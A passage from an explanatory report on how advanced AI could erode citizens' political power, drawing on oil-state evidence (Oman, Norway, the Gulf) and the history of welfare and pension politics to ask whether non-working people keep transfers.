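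Citizens could lose political power this way even if no company had a monopoly on AI. If powerful AI were cheap and available everywhere, no company could threaten to cut off a country's supply, but people with money could still use it to replace workers. Carvalho therefore thinks competition between AI companies would help with some political risks but not this one.

Complete self-sufficiency is implausible because no family could make its own advanced chips, for example. Carvalho allows for this by suggesting that rich households might trade only with one another. Even then, a government could tax their land or robots without waiting for a sale. Even if these households did not want to support the public, they would still need a way to avoid being forced to.

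Carvalho suggests some ways the rich could gain that ability. As jobs disappear, income tax would dry up just when more people needed help, and the government would have to make a deal with the AI industry to cover the shortfall. The industry could then demand a say over spending. Its owners could also pay for lobbying and persuasion. Surveillance is the best-supported part of the argument. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these reduced later unrest. This is evidence about a dictatorship making protest harder, and is weaker evidence about what an elected government could do to its voters.

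Elites also quarrel, and Carvalho concedes that citizens may have to rely on rivalry between factions, or on one faction that takes their side. In Lizzeri and Persico's theory of why the vote was extended, part of the elite likewise gained from reform. Carvalho fears that AI could instead give the elite a common interest in ending elections, and suggests choosing some legislators by lot to make parliament harder to capture.

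Rivalry between elites might not protect citizens much if persuasion becomes very cheap. In the model in *Polarization by Design* (2025), an elite that needs majority support has a reason to keep the public divided, because it can tip an evenly split public either way. If there is a second elite, each may instead prefer to unite people behind its own position, so that the other cannot win them over later. The public is then less polarised, but elites still shape what it wants.

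### Owners who need customers

A common objection to these arguments is that companies need someone to buy their products. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) tests this idea with a mathematical model. Because the model assumes that "oligarchs", the owners of modern production technology, make all political decisions, it can show how far the owners' self-interest could protect citizens who have already lost political power, but not that citizens would lose it.

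People in the model buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities up to luxuries, until their money runs out. A modern factory makes each unit cheaply but needs skilled staff to run it, so it is profitable only if enough people can afford the product. Replacing the skilled staff with AI cuts every owner's costs but also eliminates the middle class that bought the luxuries.

Suppose every good sells for 1, an AI-run factory makes it for 0.5, and each worker still earns 10 from unskilled work. Workers buy the ten most basic goods, and the factory owners make a total profit of 5 per worker. If the state then taxes a third of profits and distributes the money as a basic income, each worker gets 2 and buys two more goods. Total profit rises to 6 per worker, but the owners keep 4 instead of 5.

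The two owners whose goods workers can now afford have gone from no customers to a full market. The owners who sell necessities already had a full market and have lost a third of their profit. As a group, the owners are worse off by 1 per worker because they paid for the extra sales themselves.

The alternative to a basic income is what Saint-Paul calls post-Fordism, in which the owners block AI so that companies have to keep employing the skilled staff who buy luxuries.

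| Policy | Owners who sell necessities | Owners who sell luxuries |
|---|---|---|
| AI without a basic income | Best: everyone still buys, and skilled staff cost nothing | Worst: their customers disappear |
| AI with a basic income | Good if the tax is low, but worse than blocking AI if it is high | Best if workers get just enough to buy the product |
| Blocking AI | Better only than heavy taxes | Best if the state cannot tax enough to fund a sufficient basic income |

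The outcome depends on how the oligarchs choose policy. If an owner who sells luxuries has the final say, the result is AI with a basic income, provided the state can collect the tax. Saint-Paul proves this for a model with two skill levels, and a numerical search found no exceptions in a more general version. If owners instead compete by paying politicians, the policy with the highest total profit wins, which is AI without a basic income, because sellers of necessities can outbid sellers of luxuries.

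Popular pressure can change this result. If sellers of necessities expect AI to bring high taxes they cannot prevent, they will pay to block it. Luxury sellers may also win a ban on AI if they value staying in business for its own sake and so bid more than their profits alone would justify.

The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that workers still earn wages for unskilled labour. If robots did that work too, even sellers of necessities would run out of customers. The second is that the owners' own spending is too small to matter. Drago and Laine expect it to matter, because landowners, energy companies and AI firms could trade with each other and pursue projects such as settling Mars, with hardly any ordinary consumers involved. If they are right, the need for customers would protect very few people.

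### Could a generous country keep up with its rivals?

Drago and Laine's strongest argument against relying on democratic goodwill is that states compete with each other. A government that spends its AI taxes on a basic income has less to spend on chips, power stations and weapons, and may fall behind a government that spends nothing on its people. They draw on *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes and colleagues, 2024), which argues that states can keep only the social arrangements that survive competition with rivals. For the past two centuries, free and educated populations also made countries strong. If a technology removed this advantage, competition could force even well-meaning governments to treat people worse.

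How far a country falls behind a rival by paying its people depends on whether the payment grows with the economy. Suppose two countries each produce 10,000 a year and grow by 30% a year by reinvesting half of it. One starts taking 120 a year out of investment to give to its people, which is twice what they earned in wages when the economy produced only 100. Its economy never falls more than 2.4% behind its rival's, because the payment stays the same while output grows. If it instead pays out 1.2% of output every year, so that people share in the growth, its economy is 5% behind after ten years and 24% behind after fifty.

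On these numbers, a government could keep everyone comfortable despite competition. But letting people's incomes rise as fast as the economy would put it at a disadvantage, particularly if its rivals put their extra output into weapons.

Competition between countries may threaten human control more than it threatens payments to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries which rely on people for defence and regulation could lose to countries that hand more authority to AI. For example, a general who waits for a minister's approval could lose a war to an enemy whose machines act without approval. Governments could all agree to keep people in charge, and AI might help them negotiate and enforce such a deal. Drago and Laine would welcome that but expect AI to replace workers before the necessary institutions exist. They also reject ending the competition by letting one country or company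 win outright, because nobody could correct a winner that turned out to be corrupt.

Fast growth does let an elite be generous with a small share of the economy's output. If it paid only half of one percent to avoid a nearly hopeless revolt, that would come to 50 in an economy of 10,000, not far below the 60 that workers earned when the economy produced 100. But that money would keep people comfortable only if they could still afford what they need, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies could outbid people for land and energy. Drago and Laine accept that abundance might leave people materially well off after they have lost their power. They doubt that this comfort would last, because greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit, and people with no power could do nothing if the payments stopped.

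## What do oil states show about governments that can live without taxing their citizens?

Kuwait does not tax its citizens' incomes, because foreigners pay the government for oil that a small workforce pumps. Pessimists expect AI to put many other governments in a similar position, and the intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, the trouble that oil and other resources have caused. Oil states are the closest existing test of this fear. Some have looked after their people and others have neglected them, so comparing them may show what makes a government generous when it does not need its people's taxes.

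### Two opposite predictions

Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep an asset or firm in production. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce, including a normal profit, and sells for $70, the rent is $60. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents instead of taxes on its citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) credits the modern term to Hussein Mahdavy's 1970 work on Iran. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed it to states where foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly and only a few people help to produce it. A country that exports coffee would not count, because coffee needs many workers and the money goes to growers and traders.

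Ross describes several ways oil could protect a dictator. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend freely, which gives people less reason to demand a say in government. It can also pay for more police and soldiers. And growth from oil may not bring the social changes, such as a better-educated public, that tend to lead to democracy elsewhere.

The tax argument draws on early modern England and France, where subjects asked for representation when kings tried to tax them. But Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little sign of this in the Middle East. Heavy taxes there caused rural revolts, but the rebels did not demand democracy. If Waterbury is right, people may lose less political power than pessimists expect when a government stops needing their taxes.

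Rentier state theory predicts that rulers will use oil money to buy off the population. Economists who build formal models of dictatorship have mostly predicted that rulers will neglect the population instead. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) explain the two reasons behind this prediction. Schools and clinics bring little return to a ruler whose money comes from oil, and Drago and Laine make a similar argument about AI. Educated people are also better able to organise against the government.

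### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and concluded that oil and mineral wealth tends to make states less democratic. But comparing countries is difficult because Saudi Arabia, for example, differs from Portugal in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by following each country over time, using data from as early as 1800. They studied 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to weaken in eight of them and strengthen in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that the resource curse did not exist.

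Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that analyzing the whole period together hid a change. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year. For decades after that, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

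The yearly chance that a dictatorship would become a democracy changed soon afterwards:

| Period | Countries producing less than $100 of oil per person | Countries producing more |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

From 1981, a dictatorship that produced more than $500 of oil per person had a 0.74% chance of becoming a democracy in any given year. At the annual rates for each group, the chance of becoming a democracy at some point in the next 22 years was 56% for a dictatorship with little or no oil, 29% for one with oil, and 15% for a major producer.

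Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo mostly compared oil countries with their own past rather than with countries without oil. Oil countries did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy.

The estimated effect is modest. If Andersen and Ross assume that the effect began in 1980, about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If they assume that it began in 1984, the score falls by 4.7 points. They say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause, but this timing is what rentier state theory predicts, since in that theory oil protects rulers only once they get the money.

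Most later research supports them. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Ross points out that companies prefer to explore in stable democracies. This would make oil's effect look weaker than it is, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that dictators drill more. Between 1960 and 2008, no dictatorship with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy.

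There are exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. Oil can also weaken people's control over government even when it doesn't make them worse off. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) found that after major discoveries since 1950, incomes and education rose and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions suffered.

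### Countries that were already democratic

This evidence is mostly about dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. It is less clear whether oil can undo a democracy. Ross's 2015 review found that some studies conclude oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few suggest that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms the rest.

In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) studied 12 developing countries one at a time. They compared each country with a "synthetic" one, a blend of several countries without large oil discoveries that together had been about equally democratic beforehand, to see whether their levels of democracy diverged. They began each comparison in the year the country's oil discoveries peaked, reasoning that rulers who expect fewer new fields will try harder to keep rivals away from the remaining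 oil.

On average, the countries ended up 8% less democratic than their twins. Cameroon, for example, scored −4 on a scale from −10 to +10, while its twin reached 6. Only India and Colombia had been highly democratic before the peak, and neither showed a clear effect. Masi and Ricciuti conclude that democratic institutions can stop rulers from using oil to entrench themselves.

Two countries are very little evidence, and the twins don't resemble the real countries very closely. India's is about half Japan and two-fifths Costa Rica, while Colombia's is almost nine-tenths Spain. Both governments also still depended on taxing their people, since natural resource rents came to about 2% of India's economy and 7% of Colombia's in the years before the peak. Norway and Britain would have been more useful cases, but the study left out developed countries.

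Venezuela is a more worrying case because its government did rely on oil. The country held competitive elections from 1958, and oil money long helped the main parties keep the peace. After oil prices fell in the 1980s, living standards dropped and voters turned against those parties. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998 and began to weaken the courts and the press, and later governments stopped holding fair elections. Oil had not prevented democracy, but Venezuela's democracy had bought much of its support and was in trouble when the money ran short.

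### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Dictatorships with similar amounts of oil money have also treated their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received just over $8,000 a year per person in resource rents. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a single ruler from that decade onwards. Under Sultan Qaboos, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Under Teodoro Obiang, infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept control of the oil money.

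Eibl and Hertog's figures come from two different measures. Child mortality normally covers deaths before age five and infant mortality only those before age one, so the real gap may be even wider. However, Oman began exporting oil in 1967, whereas Equatorial Guinea's large fields did not open until the mid-1990s. That head start explains part of the difference but probably not most of it, because Oman's public services grew enormously within three years of a change of ruler.

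Oman's own history is a better test, because its government went from neglecting its people to spending generously on them with the same natural resources. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, refused to spend the new oil income on his subjects. In 1968 defence took 75% of the budget, health 1.3% and education 0.8%. Said thought schools would produce rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

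An uprising began anyway in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, fed by anger that Oman remained poor while its neighbours grew rich. By 1968 its leaders were Marxists who wanted to overthrow the monarchy, and in 1970 a second group began attacking the armed forces in the rest of the country. That July, Qaboos deposed his father with British help. British records show that both Qaboos and the British believed development was necessary to prevent a revolution.

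Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of that year. Total government spending more than doubled by 1971 and grew by another 70% in 1972. Oil income was rising fast enough for Qaboos to pay for both schools and soldiers. Defence and security still took 45% of a far larger budget in 1975, and by 1976 the government had defeated the rebellion.

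Eibl and Hertog tested whether fear had the same effect in other oil-rich countries where an organised mass movement tried to take over the central government. They used trends in countries that had not faced such a threat to estimate how each country would have developed without one. Over the 15 years after the threat began, the share of children enrolled in secondary school was on average 15 percentage points higher than the estimate. Access to health care and basic education also became more equal.

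Separatist movements had no such consistent effect, perhaps because better schools do not satisfy people who want their own country. Threats to the government also had no consistent effect in countries with little oil, where spending on schools could leave less money for soldiers. The results for oil-rich countries rest on only 7 to 16 threatened governments, depending on the measure, and are clear only for left-wing movements. Repression increased in every group, so rulers who built schools also jailed or killed opponents.

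A ruler's fear therefore explains generosity better than oil does, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Bismarck's welfare programme. Small gestures may not be enough, however. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but a small share can trigger it.

Oman weakens one of the pessimists' arguments. Drago and Laine expect a dictator to stop paying once the danger has passed, but Oman's government kept funding schools and hospitals for decades after the rebels had gone. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes tend to last because abolishing them would give opponents something to rally around, but this protects the programmes only while people are still able to rally.

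### Norway

Norway's parliament gained the power to remove governments in 1884, and all men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913. Companies did not find the first large oil field, Ekofisk, until 1969. By then Norway had strong unions, competing parties and a capable civil service, so a politician who tried to steal the oil money would have faced rivals eager to expose the theft.

The Norwegian state made sure it got most of the rent. In 1963 it claimed ownership of whatever lay under its part of the seabed. In 1972 it founded its own oil company, Statoil (now Equinor), and it still owns two-thirds of it. It also owns direct stakes in many fields. Oil companies pay 78% tax on their profits, compared with 22% for ordinary firms. They have kept investing anyway, partly because they can deduct their costs and partly because they cannot take the oil elsewhere.

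Norway's parliament set up a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, in 1990. The state pays its net oil income into the fund, which invests only abroad so that the money does not push up prices and wages at home. Under a rule introduced in 2001, the government may on average spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. Governments first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017.

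The fund is now worth more than $2 trillion, or over $350,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. Spending 3% of it a year provides about $10,700 per person. The government uses this money for its ordinary budget, including health care, schools and pensions, rather than paying it out in cash.

An ordinary majority in parliament could abandon the spending rule, and governments have exceeded its limit in emergencies such as the pandemic. But the rule has survived several changes of government. The right-wing Progress Party used to campaign for spending more of the oil money, yet its leader was finance minister when the limit fell to 3%. Norwegian voters could have voted to spend the money on themselves, but they have let the state save an enormous sum.

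Norway is good evidence that a democracy can take most of a windfall from powerful companies and share the benefits. It is weaker evidence about a country that no longer needs its people's work, because Norway has never lived without taxing its citizens. Most adults have jobs, and its oil fund covers only about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget. In Ross's ranking for the mid-1990s, fuel exports were worth 13% of Norway's economy, compared with 46% of Kuwait's. Norwegians had unions, paid taxes and could vote throughout, so nobody can tell which of these protected them.

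Botswana depended on its resources far more than Norway did. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names both as countries that did well out of them, and in Ross's data Botswana's mineral exports, mostly diamonds, were worth 35% of its economy. It was very poor at independence in 1966, shortly before the diamond discoveries, but it already had an elected government and has held elections ever since. One party won all of them until 2024, when voters removed it during a slump in diamond sales. So a country that relies on resource money can keep holding elections without being as rich as Norway, although its ruling party may be hard to beat until the money dwindles.

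### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen. Migrants, many of them from South Asia, do most of the private-sector work, including construction, taxi driving and nursing. They cannot vote, and they usually have to leave if they lose their jobs. Citizens mostly work for the government, sometimes in posts that exist mainly to give them an income. They also get free schooling and health care, cheap electricity and help with housing.

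The law in these states gives citizens a claim on the oil money and excludes migrants, even though the private economy needs the migrants most. Political standing there doesn't come from doing necessary work. Fear may again be part of the reason, since unhappy citizens can stay and organise, while the government can deport unhappy migrants. Rulers also rely on citizens to staff the ministries and much of the security forces, but need them more for their loyalty than for their output.

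The Gulf therefore offers encouraging evidence that people can live well for generations on money that their own work does little to produce, as long as the state recognises them as members. The evidence about their control over government is much less encouraging. Kuwait's parliament, first elected in 1963, was the strongest in the region and could question ministers and block laws. The emir dissolved it in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution. In the same year Qatar gave up elections to its national legislature, after holding them only once.

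For citizens without that control, benefits depend on what rulers think people will put up with. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia promised its people about $130 billion in new spending. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, the government tripled its sales tax to 15% and ended a cost-of-living allowance for state employees, and citizens could not vote against either decision. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) describes experiments in which Qataris chose between different subsidies and kinds of state spending. Their choices produced a clear ranking of the benefits they most wanted to keep. A government could use such a ranking to protect what people value, or to identify the cuts that would cause the least anger.

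### Where oil and AI differ

Oil runs out, and its decline has given citizens opportunities that AI might not. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries in which production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Some of that reflects a worldwide trend, but 15 years after the peak, the countries' democracy scores had risen about 9 points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, protests for democracy grew and elections became more competitive.

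Income from AI could keep growing, so a dictator who lived on it might never face that squeeze and would not need to educate people for the day when the money ran out. This difference makes AI worse than oil for people in dictatorships. It could help in a working democracy, because a government with a lasting source of income would find it easier to keep its promises than Venezuela's did.

Oil is also fixed in place, so governments in the 1970s could take nearly all the profit without the industry leaving. A data centre cannot move easily either, but its owner can build the next one abroad, run the same software there and report the profits in a third country. A government would find it harder to collect anything like Norway's 78% tax, and so would have less to give its people. A dictator would also find it harder to live on AI income. Oil did little to keep dictators in power until governments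 got hold of the money. With AI, the companies' owners would have the money instead, and could spend it on influencing governments.

An oil exporter's ruler loses little if the local population is too poor to buy anything, because foreigners buy most of the oil. AI companies would also sell to people at home, so a government that taxed those companies would have some reason to keep its citizens able to buy, although in Saint-Paul's model the need for customers protects people only under certain conditions. Citizens might also feel that the tax revenue was theirs if it came out of their own spending. These advantages apply mainly to countries with large AI companies. Most other countries would be like oil importers, with rents going to foreign owners and little for their governments to share.

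The most dangerous difference for citizens is that oil states still need human guards and officials, while states with advanced AI might not. Andersen and colleagues note that oil governments spend heavily to buy the loyalty of their armed forces. Eibl and Hertog argue that repression is risky because those forces may defect, which gives rulers a reason to offer welfare as well. If loyal machines replaced those forces, rulers would have less reason to offer it.

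The fall of the Shah of Iran shows that a ruler with oil money can still depend on workers and soldiers. Oil had paid for one of the largest armies in the region. In late 1978 Iran's oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the country's exports. In February 1979 the generals declared the army neutral, and the monarchy collapsed the same day. If AI had run the oilfields and the tanks, the Shah would not have needed the workers to return or the soldiers to obey.

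## Why do people who do not work already receive large transfers?

Every rich country supports retired people, who do little paid work. Most of the money comes from taxes on people who do work, and little of it comes from oil. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, treat this as grounds for hope, since governments already pay large sums to old, disabled and destitute people whose labour is not considered very valuable. Whether such payments would survive advanced AI depends on whether governments' reasons for making them require most adults to have jobs.

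### From almost nothing to a fifth of the economy

For most of history, people who could not support themselves got very little from anyone outside their families. In *Social spending and the welfare state*, the economic historian Peter Lindert estimates that charities almost never gave as much as 1% of national income between 1500 and 1820. Governments did little more until the twentieth century. His figures for public social spending cover pensions, health care, benefits and housing, but not schools. He gives them as shares of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year.

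| Country | 1880 | 1930 | 1960 | 1980 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.9% | 2.7% | 10.2% | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| France | 0.5% | 1.1% | 13.4% | 20.1% | 31.0% |
| Germany | 0.5% | 5.0% | 18.1% | 21.8% | 25.9% |
| Sweden | 0.7% | 2.6% | 10.8% | 24.8% | 26.3% |
| United States | 0.3% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 12.8% | 19.4% |
| Japan | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

No country spent a fifth of its GDP on social programs before the 1960s. This spending has grown more slowly since the mid-1980s, as Kenworthy notes in *The Good Society*, but there has been no general decline. According to the OECD's *Social spending*, Austria, Finland and France each spent just over 30% of GDP in 2024, while Ireland, Mexico and Turkey were among the countries that spent 15% or less.

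Lindert's earlier book, *Growing Public*, attributes the growth of social transfers since 1880 largely to democratisation. Ageing populations, rising incomes and globalisation also contributed, as did changes in how much middle-income voters identified with people who needed help.

But extending the vote has not always helped the poor. Poor relief in England and Wales was unusually generous in 1820, when British social spending came to 2.7% of GDP. Parliament cut relief sharply in 1834, after the 1832 Act had given the vote to more of the property owners whose local taxes paid for relief. Spending had fallen to 1.1% by 1840, but the decline began before 1832, so the new voters cannot explain all of it.

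### Most of it goes to the old and the sick

The OECD's *Social Expenditure (SOCX) Update 2023* (2023) breaks down average spending in 2019, the last year before the pandemic distorted it:

| Type of spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Old-age and survivors' pensions | 7.7% |
| Health care | 5.8% |
| Other services, such as childcare and home help | 2.3% |
| Cash for sick and disabled people | 1.6% |
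| Cash for families | 1.1% |
| Unemployment benefits | 0.6% |
| Other cash support | 0.4% |

Some transfers support people the economy needs. Health care keeps workers fit, and childcare lets parents take jobs. Pensions are better evidence that political power can outlast economic power, because most pensioners will never work again. Pension spending is also still growing. The OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* forecasts a rise from 8.8% of GDP to 10.0% by 2050, on average across 32 countries.

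Pensions did not grow simply because people live longer. A country's pension bill, as a share of GDP, is:

share of people who are over 65 × average benefit per older person, relative to GDP per head

French pension spending rose from about 0.3% of GDP in 1910 to 13.6% in 2010, mainly because the state chose to pay each old person far more. The share of people over 65 doubled from 8.4% to 17%, which by itself would have raised spending to only about 0.5% of GDP. The average benefit rose from about 3% of GDP per head to 80%.

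### What would a poor majority vote for?

A simple explanation for transfers is that most voters gain from them. The economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard gave this idea its standard form in 1981. In a simplified version of their model, the state taxes all incomes at the same rate, t, and shares the revenue equally. Taxes discourage people from earning, so the revenue per person is:

(t − t²) × mean income

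A tax of 10% raises 9% of mean income, and a tax of 50% raises 25%. Above 50%, revenue falls.

Now take a voter who earns a fraction m of the mean. Measured in mean incomes, this voter keeps (1 − t) × m after tax and gets t − t² back from the state. The total is highest when:

t = (1 − m) / 2

If the mean income is 100, a voter who earns 70 prefers a tax of 15%, paying 10.50 and getting back 12.75. At 30%, the same voter would pay 21 and get back 21. A voter who earns 10 prefers 45%, paying 4.50 and getting back 24.75. Anyone who earns the mean or more wants no tax.

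If people vote on the tax rate alone, the voter with the median income decides. Poorer voters want a higher rate and richer voters want a lower one, so no other rate can win a majority against the median voter's choice. The median voter usually earns less than the mean, because a few very high incomes pull the mean up. If automation cut the median voter's income from 70% of the mean to 10%, the winning tax rate would triple from 15% to 45%. Each person would then receive about a quarter of the mean income, which would be a very large income by today's standards if the economy had grown a hundredfold.

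The model predicts that more unequal countries will redistribute more, but this is often not the case. American incomes are more unequal than Swedish ones, yet the United States redistributes less. One reason is that poor voters may choose a party for its views on religion or immigration rather than tax. Poor people are also less likely to vote, and some may oppose higher taxes because they expect to be richer one day. Wealthy donors and lobbyists can also influence what parties offer.

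Middle-income voters may also feel little in common with the poor. Among industrial democracies, social spending has tended to be lower where middle incomes were further above low incomes. This pattern is bad for the poor today, but advanced AI might give the two groups more in common by eliminating the wages of both.

The OECD's *Social policy* overview reports that in an OECD survey across 27 countries, 72% of people wanted their government to do more for their economic security and only 5% wanted it to do less. Yet spending has grown slowly for decades, and people who want more help may still disagree about who should pay for it.

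In the model, the government also pays everyone the same amount, which hardly any real government does. Lindert finds that pensions in Latin America, southern Europe and eastern Europe favour people who had better-paid jobs, including civil servants and soldiers. Much government spending goes to people who were never poor, so a theory about the poor outvoting the rich can explain only part of it.

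### Do pensioners get pensions because they vote?

Older people might do better than the poor because they are better at defending their benefits. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson examined Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's attempts to cut social programmes. Most of the programmes survived. Pierson argued that people notice when they lose a benefit, while each taxpayer saves too little from the cut to care. Programmes also create groups that will defend them. In 1981 Reagan proposed smaller pensions for people who retired early, and the Senate voted 96–0 against the idea. Thatcher had more success with a less visible change. From 1980 the British state pension rose only with prices, even when wages rose faster, so it fell further behind wages over time.

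Vlandas, in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia*, argues that ageing makes it even harder for governments to refuse pensioners' demands. One in five people in the European Union is 65 or over, and older people are more likely to vote. They are also more opposed to pension cuts and generally less keen on spending on schools. Since they live on pensions and savings, they punish governments for inflation but are relatively indifferent to unemployment. Vlandas expects economic stagnation as governments spend money on pensions that they could have invested in the young. He notes that in Britain, where growth was disappointing but pensions were safe, nearly 70% of people over 70 voted for the governing Conservatives in 2019.

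If Vlandas is right, people who do no work can get the policies they want even when those policies harm the economy. Alexander-Shaw, in *Interrogating the Political Economy of Age*, doubts that older voters are so united or so selfish. More British pensioners want extra spending on education (four in ten) than on pensions (three in ten). But Alexander-Shaw accepts that older voters can defend a particular interest. In 2017 a proposal to make people pay for social care out of their property wealth helped to deprive Theresa May of her majority. Both accounts could be right, since blocking a loss requires much less agreement than running an economy.

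Lindert shows that benefits per older person have been falling relative to other incomes in Germany since 1987 and in Sweden since 1992, even though older people made up a growing share of voters. Pensions in both countries still bought as much as before.

Estonia is a more extreme case. The OECD's *Old-age income poverty* counts people as poor if their income is below half the national median. By that standard, 37% of Estonians over 65 were poor in 2022, up from about 7.5% in 2011. The 2011 figure was unusually low because a slump had cut workers' incomes, but pensions then did not keep up as wages recovered and grew. Estonia's pensioners could vote in democratic elections throughout. Voting seems to protect people better against visible benefit cuts than against falling behind as other people's incomes grow, and AI-driven growth could widen that gap much faster.

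### Dictatorships pay pensions too

Voting does not seem to be the main reason for public pensions, because dictatorships spend about as much on them as similar democracies. *Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2002) compared 90 countries between 1960 and 1990. Complete democracies spent 3.7 percentage points more of their GDP on public pensions than complete dictatorships, but democracies were also richer and had more old people. After adjustment for income and age, the gap disappeared or became slightly negative.

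They also followed nine countries in southern Europe and South America, several of which changed their form of government. Mulligan reports in *Political and Economic Forces Sustaining Social Security* (2005) that, in most cases, pensions in a country that became democratic did not change relative to those of its democratic neighbours. Greece and Chile were exceptions. Greek pension spending grew slowly under the military regime of 1967–74, as the voting theory predicts, while Chile's grew mostly under undemocratic governments.

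Undemocratic governments also founded some of the earliest schemes, including Germany's in the 1880s and the Soviet Union's in 1922. Britain, which was more democratic, did not follow Germany until 1908.

These findings conflict less with Lindert's than they seem to. Lindert credits democracy with much of the growth in transfers since 1880, while the 90-country comparison begins in 1960, when dictators could copy schemes that already worked elsewhere. Mulligan and colleagues point out that dictators may adopt such schemes to give people less reason to revolt. If so, the comparison understates how much democracy matters, because the example set by democracies also raised pensions in dictatorships.

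So people might keep their payments even if they lost their say over the government. But most of these dictators needed workers, and usually taxed their wages to fund the pensions, so we can infer little about what a ruler who needs neither workers nor their consent would do.

Mulligan suggests another reason why pensioners do well under very different governments. Workers want different things from politics, depending on their trade. A steelworker may care most about tariffs and a teacher about school budgets. Retired people have no trade to protect, so they can concentrate on their pensions, and they have more time for politics. Being out of work may be an advantage in lobbying, at least while most other people have jobs.

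### A right that people have paid for

Franklin Roosevelt funded Social Security, the American public pension, with a tax on wages so that workers would feel they had earned their pensions. With those taxes in place, he said, "no damn politician can ever scrap my Social Security program".

Workers' claim to their Social Security pensions is stronger in politics than in law. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, paid into Social Security for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him for having been a Communist in the 1930s and stopped his pension. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1960, ruling that workers have no property right in their future benefits. Congress could legally reduce everyone's pension, but few politicians would dare to tell people that they won't get back what they paid in.

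South Korea shows that people who worked hard can still be poor in old age if they paid little into a pension scheme. The national scheme began only in 1988 and took another decade to reach most workers, so many of the oldest Koreans get little from it. The OECD counts 54% of Koreans over 75 as poor, compared with 30% of those aged 66 to 75. Both groups vote in the same elections, and the older one helped build one of the fastest-growing economies in history, but the state did not reward that work with an adequate pension. It pays a basic pension to the poorer 70% of older people, whether or not they contributed, but the amount is small.

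Contributions explain only part of the gap between the two groups, because younger pensioners are also more likely to have jobs. According to the OECD (2025), 57% of Koreans aged 65 to 69 work, more than twice the OECD average. Some people who count as poor also own valuable homes. But The Korea Times (2026) reports that the overall poverty rate among older people has fallen below 40% for the first time, mainly because a generation with more assets, higher incomes and better pension coverage has retired. A 2025 reform raised contributions from 9% to 13% of pay and promised larger pensions to future retirees, but it does little for people who are already old.

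### Workers who expect to grow old

Workers may support pensions because they expect to draw one themselves. The economist Edgar Browning argued in 1975 that the old and the middle-aged together form a majority for generous pensions. Suppose people pay 10 a year into a scheme from age 20 to 60 and then draw 20 a year until they die at 80. Ignoring interest, a 20-year-old will pay in 400 and get 400 back. A 45-year-old has only 150 left to pay but will still get 400, so they would lose 250 if the scheme were abolished and have good reason to vote to keep it.

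On this view, much of the welfare state is less generous than it looks, because it moves money from taxpayers' working years to their own old age more than it moves money to other people. This depends on the scheme lasting long enough for them to benefit.

Public pensions also spare many workers from having to pay their parents' rent and food bills themselves, which would be most expensive for those with poor parents. Some economists therefore see pensions as a replacement for care that families used to provide. But family feeling cannot explain much about when or where pensions became generous, because it existed long before 1880. South Korea had a strong tradition of children supporting their parents, and its governments relied on this instead of paying more. When fewer children supported their parents, many old people were left poor.

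### Adults who could have jobs

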